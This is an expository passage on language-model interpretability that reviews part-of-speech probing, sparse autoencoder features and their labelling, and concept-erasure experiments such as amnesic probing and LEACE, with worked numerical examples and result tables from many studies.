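"Fun" is a noun in "we had fun" and behaves like an adjective in "a fun evening". Speakers disagree about whether "so fun" and "funner" are acceptable. An annotator who has to give each word one tag must choose noun or adjective, but a hidden state can lie anywhere between those of typical nouns and typical adjectives. In principle, it can therefore represent a borderline word better than a written label can.

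It is hard to tell from a probe whether a model represents a word as something between a noun and an adjective. Suppose a probe gives "fun" a probability of 0.6 for "adjective" and 0.4 for "noun". The hidden state could be intermediate, but the probe would give similar numbers if annotators had tagged such words inconsistently or if it had been trained on too few examples. It would be more informative to train the probe only on clear nouns and clear adjectives, and then compare its scores for "fun" in sentences that speakers find more or less acceptable.

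Probe errors are concentrated where nouns are hard to tell from adjectives. Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten non-linear probes. The non-linear probes improved on the linear ones most in telling nouns from adjectives inside phrases. In "rental equipment", for example, the treebank tags "rental" as an adjective, but the linear probes tagged it as a noun. Hewitt and Liang call the distinction "quite subtle", and "rental" is a noun in other sentences. A different annotator might therefore have chosen the linear probe's tag for some of the 2.8% of words it got wrong.

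### Does grammar come before meaning?

Lee and Trott write that a model's first few layers mainly process syntax and that later layers process the passage as a whole, and their diagram shows the same order. The best-known evidence for such an order is the 2019 study by Tenney and colleagues.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" (Tenney et al., 2019) used eight labelling tasks and two methods to measure where linguistic information appears in the 24-layer version of BERT. The first method trained a series of probes for each task. One probe had access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on, so the improvement at each step shows what the new layer adds. The second method trained a single probe with access to all layers, which learned how much weight to give each one. On both measures, part of speech came earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical links between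 words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

The order held on average but not in every sentence. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. In later layers they labelled "china today" as a proper noun, the name of a television network, and the labels for its semantic role changed after that. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city. They changed this to an organisation, the sports team, only after labelling it as the thing being "smoked". Here the word's type seems to have depended on information about the meaning of the sentence.

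The two measures also differed on which layers mattered most. For many tasks, accuracy improved most in layers 1 to 7, whereas the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow statistics. This is a particular problem for part of speech, because many words can be tagged without context. Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest that early layers have an advantage simply because words are easier to recognise there.

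In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the earlier paper's evidence. According to the summary in Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), they argue that depth alone does not fully explain the pattern. Li and Subramani also cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers. Lee and Trott's statement therefore reasonably describes when much of the syntax becomes readable in these older models, but it does not show that a model finishes processing grammar before it starts processing meaning.

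### Twenty-five models and six languages

Most of this work used models from 2018 and 2019. Li and Subramani extended it to 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, and to English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, they trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as "plural" or "past tense", and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to. For example, "walk" and "walked" have the same lexeme. When a model split a word into several tokens, they used the hidden state of the last token.

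Linear probes identified English inflection at every depth, with accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0. Accuracy was similar in most other languages and slightly lower in Turkish, at 0.8 to 0.9. Lexeme accuracy in English started at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth. The decline was steepest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25.

Li and Subramani put the selectivity for inflection at 0.4 to 0.6. Their detailed results for English show that this does not hold at the input, where selectivity ranges from about 0.02 to 0.35. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the probe's score on random labels, which explains the difference:

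| Model and layer | Inflection | Random labels | Selectivity | Lexeme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, input | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| BERT-Base, last layer | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-6.9B, input | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B, last layer | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, input | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, last layer | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

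At Pythia's input, a linear probe learned random labels almost as well as real inflections. Its score on real inflections barely changed between the input and the last layer, so selectivity, the gap between the two scores, rose almost entirely because the random labels became harder to learn. Even so, the probe could still read inflection in deep layers, where memorising word forms worked much less well.

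Selectivity for lexemes was close to zero overall and below 0.2 in English. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. But "walked" belongs to "walk" in every sentence, so predicting the lexeme is close to a lookup by word form, like the control task. Selectivity would be low even if the hidden states identified every word perfectly. Li and Subramani mention a different difficulty with the decline in accuracy, which is that there are far more lexemes than inflections and rare words account for many of the errors.

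Lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for probes on the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 for probes on the outputs of attention alone, which fits the additive rule. In partly trained versions of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, probes could already identify inflection in the earliest versions tested, while lexeme accuracy tended to fall as training went on.

In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few coordinates in the middle layers had very large values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so one or two directions could account for most of the variation between hidden states. Linear probes still identified inflection from Qwen2.5-1.5B's middle layer with 96% accuracy, because the information was in small differences that would not appear in a summary of the largest variations.

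For the running example, "cash", the main limitation is that inflection differs from part of speech. The two overlap, since only verbs have a past tense, but endings such as "-ed" reveal many inflections without context. Li and Subramani did not separately examine forms that serve several functions, such as English verb forms that can be either infinitive or present tense. "Cash" is one of these forms, and it is also a singular noun.

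In a steering experiment, Li and Subramani tried to turn a past tense into an "-ing" form. They subtracted the average hidden state of past-tense words from that of "-ing" words, then added a multiple of the difference to the hidden state of a word like "jumped". In most models, this changed the predicted category in 98 to 100% of cases, but the prediction came from their own linear probe, not from the language model. A linear probe's score is a dot product, so adding enough of a vector that points towards the "-ing" average will change its answer almost automatically, whether or not any later layer responds to that direction. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on the model's output. Other researchers have tested whether a model uses the probed information by erasing it and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

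### Predicting meaning from word vectors

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt to explain language models with two established methods. One is closely related to part-of-speech probing. It predicts properties of a concept, such as "can fly" or "made of wood", from the word vector at layer 0. The properties come from lists that psychologists compiled by asking people about everyday things.

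Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the procedure with properties that they had shuffled or corrupted. On one list of 541 concepts, the real properties scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shuffled ones scored 0.10. Predicting the real list from itself scored only 0.27, because the list is so sparse that the method can't do much better. On another list, the real properties scored 0.74 and the shuffled ones 0.30. They call the shuffled results nearly as good as the real ones, which these scores don't support. But the method can still score well above zero when the labels are wrong. Random values scored only 0.01, so the shuffled lists must have kept some structure the method could use.

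In a further test, they replaced correct general categories, such as "bird", with random ones, and the score on the first list fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. The drop may have been small partly because they left all the other properties intact, so most of what the method had to predict was still correct.

Reading relationships between words from attention weights also failed. The resulting diagrams still looked linguistically plausible after the researchers shuffled the word vectors or added noise. By the middle layers, the hidden state at a position was also much less similar to the original word vector, so the researchers could not safely treat a line between two positions as a relationship between the two words.

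## Sparse autoencoder features as readable labels

Unlike a part-of-speech probe, which can only assign the tags that researchers gave it, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no tags. It learns a large dictionary of directions from hidden states and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. People then try to name the directions. The result can look much like the notes in Lee and Trott's diagram, which makes SAEs the most direct attempt to turn a hidden state into a list of labels.

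### How an SAE rebuilds a hidden state

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every entry in the dictionary:

activation_i = ReLU(encoder row_i · x + offset_i)

Here *x* is the hidden state, and ReLU is the rectifier described earlier. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

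rebuilt x = offset + sum over i of activation_i × direction_i

Training adjusts the rows, directions and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × sum over i of activation_i × |direction_i|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and so pushes most activations to zero. λ sets the penalty's weight. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active at each token. Some newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* highest activations.

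Nothing in the loss measures whether a person can understand an entry. Take the earlier hidden state for "cash", (4.2, 2.6), and suppose the dictionary has a "verb" entry with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a "money" entry with direction (0.8, −0.6). Together they rebuild the vector exactly:

4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4.2, 2.6)

The two activations add up to 6.4. A single entry pointing straight at (4.2, 2.6) would give an equally good reconstruction with an activation of 4.9, and so a smaller penalty. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours one entry for "cash as a verb" over two general entries that a reader would probably find more useful. Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy" for their goal of finding entries that people can interpret and that explain the model's behaviour.

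Researchers usually call the entries "features". That name suggests that the entries match properties the model represents, which is in question, so "entry" is the safer word.

### Naming the entries

Training gives each entry a direction but no name. To find a name, researchers collect passages in which the entry is active and look for what they have in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this for a small one-layer model. Their SAE had 4,096 entries and rebuilt the activations of the model's 512 feed-forward neurons, not the residual stream. Anthropic's Claude read passages marked with an entry's activations, wrote a description, then predicted the activations on new passages from the description alone. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the better the description.

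By this measure, the entries were much easier to interpret than the neurons. One of the researchers also rated both without knowing which items were neurons, and got the same result. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it stood for. The median entry scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

A label based on the passages that activate an entry describes when the entry is active, which may differ from what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore ignored the passages and calculated which next tokens each entry makes more likely. In SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the entries favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". Setting such an entry to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B usually changed the score of the expected token far more than setting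 a comparison entry to zero. This fraction of a quarter depends on the cutoffs they chose, and an entry can have a clear meaning without favouring any particular next token. But for most entries, a label based on passages does not show what the model does with them.

### The entries for "growing"

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) looked up the word "growing", from the *Moby-Dick* sentence that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim", in the feature dictionary from Bricken and colleagues. He found four features with a noticeable activation on that word.

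| Entry | Activation (% of maximum) | Human label | Machine label, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 45.44 | "grow", "grown" | Forms of "grow", especially for literal increases in size or quantity |
| 3962 | 15.02 | Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (marked with a question mark) | First-person pronouns, actions, and adverbs about the passage of time |
| 3139 | 12.43 | Words ending in "-ing" | Verbs ending in "-ing" |
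| 3663 | 8.29 | Physical or body-related verbs | Physical actions and states involving force or effort |

Entries 347 and 3139 together identify the word form. No entry represents verbs in general, and the closest is the one with the machine-generated label for "-ing". Entry 3962 is partly about the words that may follow, since it makes "myself", "my" and "me" more likely as the next token. None of the labels covers the meaning "becoming", which "growing" has here, and entry 347 is supposed to be most active for literal growth.

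The machine label for entry 3663 looks wrong, because growing grim takes no physical effort. Grindrod checked the passages with the highest activations and found verbs that go with body parts, as in "his knees flexed". When this GPT-type model processes "growing", it has no access to the later mention of the mouth that makes this pattern seem to fit the sentence. The entry might reflect a prediction that a body part will follow, or it might respond to "growing" for some other reason. Someone who has read the whole sentence can easily overestimate how well a label fits.

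Grindrod picked this example because it was unusually clean. Most tokens activate more entries, some of which are hard to connect with the word's meaning.

### Does meaning divide into parts?

Grindrod argues that rebuilding a word's vector by adding SAE entries together does not show that the word's meaning consists of those entries, as if "king" were "masculine" plus "royal" plus "leader". He gives an analogy. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be identical. You could use the same strip to reassemble several different words, but no strip would be part of a word's meaning.

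Many sparse autoencoder features make sense to people, and this is the best evidence that they are parts of meaning. Grindrod replies that they are the wrong sort of thing, because basic parts of meaning should be general and there should be fewer of them than words. A random sample of features for Gemma 2 2B includes ones for roofing materials, air conditioning systems, aviation regulations and the "namespace" keyword in computer code. One sparse autoencoder has 34 million features, far more than there are words.

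The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older problem that also applies here. If the meaning of "red" is "colour" plus something else, that something else must already pick out red things. All red things are coloured, so "colour" adds nothing. Grindrod sees a similar problem in the list for "growing", where the "grow" entry supplies most of the meaning and the others add little.

Grindrod prefers holism, the view that a word's meaning lies in how similar it is to other words. On this view, SAE entries are extra points in the same network of similarities, not the parts that make up a word's meaning. However, a network needs separate points, and there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that most in-between directions mean nothing, since we would not expect a sensible concept halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems".

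That is plausible for salt and air conditioning, but it does not always hold. A hidden state between noun and adjective, as suggested earlier for "fun", would be meaningful, and Grindrod allows for exceptions such as "tall". The objections to entries as basic parts also don't establish holism, because meanings could have parts that SAEs fail to find. The negative half of the argument is stronger, and experiments on SAEs support it.

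### Why the dictionary is not the model's own list

The entries depend on the dictionary size researchers choose. With 512 entries, the SAE from Bricken and colleagues had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 entries it had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" entry became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew from one million to four million to 34 million entries.

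This splitting can reflect a real distinction that the smaller dictionary missed. For example, the base64 entry for digits makes another digit less likely to come next. This is correct, because the software that cuts text into tokens would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. Bricken and colleagues suspect that a large enough dictionary would reach a set of true features, but even the 34-million-entry dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the others by combining broader entries, as "large city, not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

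A more serious problem is that an entry can be inactive on text that fits its label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an entry in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that responded to words starting with "s" but was inactive on "short", where an entry specific to that word was active instead. The direction of the "short" entry pointed slightly towards "starts with S", and its activation was about five times the general entry's usual level, so it supplied roughly the same amount of that property. Setting the "short" entry to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of the entry that pointed towards "starts with S". The model was therefore using first-letter information from the "short" entry while the entry labelled for that information was inactive.

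Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. An entry for "cash" used as a verb can also encode the fact that the word is a verb, so the SAE gets a lower penalty by activating that entry alone. They reproduced the effect with four invented features and an SAE with four entries. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when feature B occurred only with feature A, it learned one entry for "A without B" and another for "A and B combined". Absorption also appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. So if a "verb" entry is inactive at "cash", the hidden state may still contain the information that "cash" is a verb.

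Training the same SAE twice also gives different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting values, pairing the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible. A pair counts as shared if its encoder rows and its decoder directions both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means pointing the same way. Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared entries had good descriptions, so an entry that is easy to label may not appear again when the SAE is retrained. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

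Runs differ partly in how they divide up the same information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report that the entries that recur across runs contribute most to rebuilding the vector and preserving the model's predictions. The other entries matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. As a group, though, they cover sets of directions that do recur, and each run divides these sets differently. For example, two runs can recover the same plane but represent it with different directions.

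Finally, the list leaves out part of the vector. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance, a measure of how much hidden states differ from their average, so up to 35% was unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced neuron activations with the SAE's reconstructions, their model lost 21% of the predictive benefit of its feed-forward step. With a larger list of 131,072 entries, it lost 5.5%.

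### Massive activations

An SAE can score almost perfectly on explained variance even if it reconstructs only one direction well. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to massive activations, the few enormous values that Li and Subramani also found in hidden states. In the middle layers of ten models, these values caused 70 to 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The variance outside it was only about 0.1% of the total, so missing a third of it hardly affected the score.

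Massive activations also distort the ranking of entries by importance. The usual test sets an entry to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. In five strongly affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important entries had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main direction is (1, 0) and an SAE has to rebuild the vector (6, 0). One run might do it like this:

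5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (6, 0)

Another run might find a different pair:

3.75 × (0.8, 0.6) + 3.75 × (0.8, −0.6) = (6, 0)

Both pairs reconstruct (6, 0) exactly, because the parts that point away from the main direction cancel. Removing (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3, −4), which is far from (6, 0), so that entry looks essential even though another run could do without it. TopK training limits how many entries are active but not how large their activations are, so both pairs satisfy it equally. A penalty on activation size would favour a single entry along (1, 0), which needs an activation of 6, while the pairs need totals of 10 and 7.5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of top-50 entries that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

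The main proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction from the hidden states before training and add it back afterwards. With this change, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 entries recurred across runs in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, the figure was still only 44 to 68%, so massive activations explain why the most important entries differ between runs, but not why entries differ in general. The two Gemma 2 models had reproducible top entries even without the remedy, and the completeness of the published Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries is hardly overstated.

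The choice of entries affects whether an edit works. Delisle and Tan tried to switch models between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 entries. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked in 31.9% of cases after they excluded entries that overlapped with the main direction.

### Changing outputs through labelled entries

Many labels predict what happens when researchers change a feature's activation. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. It also activated on the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

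Another feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and to other bugs such as division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Forcing the feature to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code. When the code had a bug, forcing the feature to a strongly negative value made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the label "error in code" fits both the text that activates the feature and its effect on the model's output.

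These interventions use activations well outside the normal range, and Grindrod notes that they often make a model produce nonsense. Setting entries to zero is a less artificial test. For the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the entries that most affected the choice of "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Some of the entries with the highest activations were less informative, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be". A list sorted by activation therefore may not start with the entries that matter most for the prediction.

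Templeton and colleagues found it harder to check whether a feature is active every time its concept appears. Absorption causes a feature to be inactive in some cases where its concept does appear, and a successful steering experiment would not reveal this failure.

### Circuits made of single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether researchers need a learned dictionary. They studied the neurons inside the feed-forward step, where the axes do matter. For openings such as "The parents", which can continue with "are" but not "is", they ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their contribution to the correct verb form, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activation. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct form, which is comparable to the best results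 with SAE entries. Earlier studies had often measured the output of the feed-forward step, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together, which makes the circuit needed about 100 times larger.

The researchers also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 that contributed to the answer, and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

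These results are compatible with the low ratings Bricken and colleagues gave neurons. Arora and colleagues show that a few neurons can be enough for one task, but they don't show that each neuron has the same meaning in all texts. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons also help compute updates, so a list of active neurons is not a list of what the hidden state contains. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

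## Whether the model uses the grammatical information that can be read from it

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden state. The model uses the property if its output depends on it. Comparing hidden states to annotations conflates the two. A model can only use information that its hidden states contain, but some of that information may not affect its output. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "encoding" for the directions from which a property can be read. An encoding is functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does.

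### A direction that a later step cannot read

A later step reads the hidden state *h* by multiplying it with a learned matrix W. If Wv = 0 for some direction v, adding any amount *s* of v leaves the result unchanged:

W(h + s × v) = Wh + s × Wv = Wh

In the earlier example, a verb update moved "cash" from (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6) along v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a later step has a matrix with the single row (0.8, −0.6):

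before: 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8

after: 0.8 × 4.2 − 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.8

The reading of a probe along v rises from 2.6 to 4.6, so the probe can label the word perfectly. The later step receives 1.8 in both cases, so this difference does not affect it.

A matrix's null space is the set of vectors it turns into zero. In Pythia-70m, each attention head computes its value by using a matrix to reduce 512 numbers to 64. That matrix's null space has at least 448 dimensions, and changing the input along them doesn't change the head's value. Other heads in the layer may still use those dimensions, because the eight heads together produce 512 numbers. A direction is unused only if no later step that affects the output depends on it.

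Normalisation rescales the longer vector, which lowers the step's reading from 0.80 to 0.52. A direction can therefore affect a step even when the step cannot use it to identify verbs.

### How erasure works

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erase a property and measure the effect in five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict part of speech from the hidden states at one layer.
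2. Remove the probe's directions from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common tag.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered hidden states and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions, since almost any damage to a hidden state makes predictions worse.

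Removing a direction v of length 1 means subtracting as much of v as the vector contains:

new h = h − (h · v) × v

For "cash" after the verb update, this gives (4.2, 2.6) − 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). Erasure also turns the original word vector, (3, 1), into (1.44, −1.08). It therefore removes both the "verb" component already in the word vector and the part that came from context.

Many researchers skip the third step and remove only one direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example of what goes wrong. Let *y* be 1 for verbs and 0 for other words, and suppose the hidden state stores *y* twice, as (y, y). If a probe uses only the first number, removing its direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read *y*. The model's accuracy drops sharply if it uses the first number, even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its accuracy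 doesn't change, even though it depends on *y*.

Jiang found the same problem in small models trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Removing one direction reduced their accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe did as well as before. When Jiang repeated the removal until no linear probe worked, two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on their tasks. Removing the same number of random directions reduced their accuracy by less than 3%.

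### Erasing part of speech from BERT

Elazar and colleagues studied the 12-layer version of BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. They erased each property after the last layer, just before the model predicts a word. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was 94%.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy, random directions |
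|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be read from the hidden states but is unused. A probe identifies them more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet erasing them did not harm the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much harm erasure caused.

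Repeating the experiment with the target word masked lowered BERT's accuracy to 57.0% before any erasure. Erasing the 12 tags lowered it further to 33.3%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The drop was largest for function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 47% to 35% on verbs. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a".

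In a narrower test, the closest to deleting the label "(verb)", Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between verbs and all other words. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.6%. Erasing random directions instead lowered it to between 56.1% and 56.5%, so the verb distinction itself accounts for about one percentage point or less. Erasing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered accuracy to 51.0%. At this late stage, BERT's predictions depend much more on whether a word is a determiner than on whether it is a verb.

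### Erasing part of speech from every layer

Removing 264 of 768 dimensions changes the hidden states drastically. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced a gentler method in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than guessing if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. LEACE therefore makes the averages for nouns, verbs and the other classes equal, while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. With 18 part-of-speech tags, it removed 17 dimensions from BERT's hidden states, whereas twenty rounds of the older method removed 360 and still left some of the information in place.

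Because LEACE does so little damage, Belrose and colleagues could erase part of speech at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They worked from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure to the hidden states that the earlier erasures had produced. They then measured how well GPT-type models predicted ordinary text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies alone |
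|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. The random control supports them, but all three Pythia models in the table did suspiciously badly after the erasure, predicting worse than a method that uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part of speech should still benefit from the topic of the text, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too. The size of the effect also depends on the erasure technique. An older one raised the figure for LLaMA 7B to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues note that it would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

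In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with both methods. BERT again started at 94.1%.

| Method | 12 tags erased | Random control | 45 tags erased | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

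The replication did not reproduce the original result for 45 tags. The repeated probes needed 765 projections this time, and the same number of random projections lowered accuracy even more. With LEACE, erasing either set of tags lowered accuracy more than erasing random directions, but erasing the 12 tags lowered it by only four percentage points, compared with 32 in the original study. Accuracy again fell most for determiners and conjunctions, and it did not fall at all for verbs. These figures come from a single run, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that other runs gave similar results.

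### Overlapping information and nonlinear traces

Erasure can remove more than the intended property. A word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so a part-of-speech probe may rely partly on position, and removing the probe's directions would then also remove some information about position. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed in theory and in experiments that repeated projection also damages useful parts of the vector unrelated to the property.

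Elazar and colleagues checked for collateral damage by giving the correct tags back to BERT as an extra input and retraining its final prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 tags. An intact BERT also gains three to four points when it receives the tags, so the recovery was nearly complete. This makes extensive collateral damage less likely, though the retraining may have compensated for some of it.

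Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose verbs have the hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and nouns have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) for both classes, so a linear probe does no better than chance and LEACE has nothing to remove. But a feed-forward step can still distinguish the classes, because the two numbers have the same sign for verbs and opposite signs for nouns.

BERT's later layers can probably recover a word's part of speech after it has been erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 part-of-speech tags at one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Later layers could have worked out the part of speech again from each word's identity, which the erasure had left largely intact.

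*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports more encouraging results. After LEACE had erased syntactic information from models trained to translate, a linear probe found almost none of it in the final encoder layer, and word-for-word translation hardly got worse. This is good evidence that the erasure did little damage to other information, but weaker evidence that it left no nonlinear traces of syntax, since a linear probe would miss them.

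Changing individual entries of a sparse autoencoder is a more selective test than erasing a whole property. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) applied this test to a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. The entries most closely aligned with the probe and those with the most influence on the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared entries changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of entries aligned only with the probe and 1% for random entries.

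### Grammatical number as a test

Part of speech is hard to test because no single prediction depends on it alone. Grammatical number is easier because the correct choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

Lasri and colleagues studied how BERT chooses between singular and plural verb forms. Probes could read number almost perfectly from both nouns and verbs, but they used different directions. Erasing the noun probe's directions at the subject noun made BERT worse at choosing the verb form, while erasing the verb probe's directions there did no harm. The reverse held at the masked verb. BERT therefore relies on different directions for number at the noun and at the verb, even though a grammarian would label both words "plural".

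Solinsky and Pakhomov published a much more detailed study of number in November 2026. For Pythia-70m, they wanted to know which SAE entries at a noun influence the verb, and by what route. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in the number of one noun:

- "The man in the park" and "The men in the park".
- "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", where the next verb has to agree with the first noun.
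- Prompts such as "The man that the dog", where the next verb has to agree with the second noun.
- 200 pairs of longer prompts, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for".

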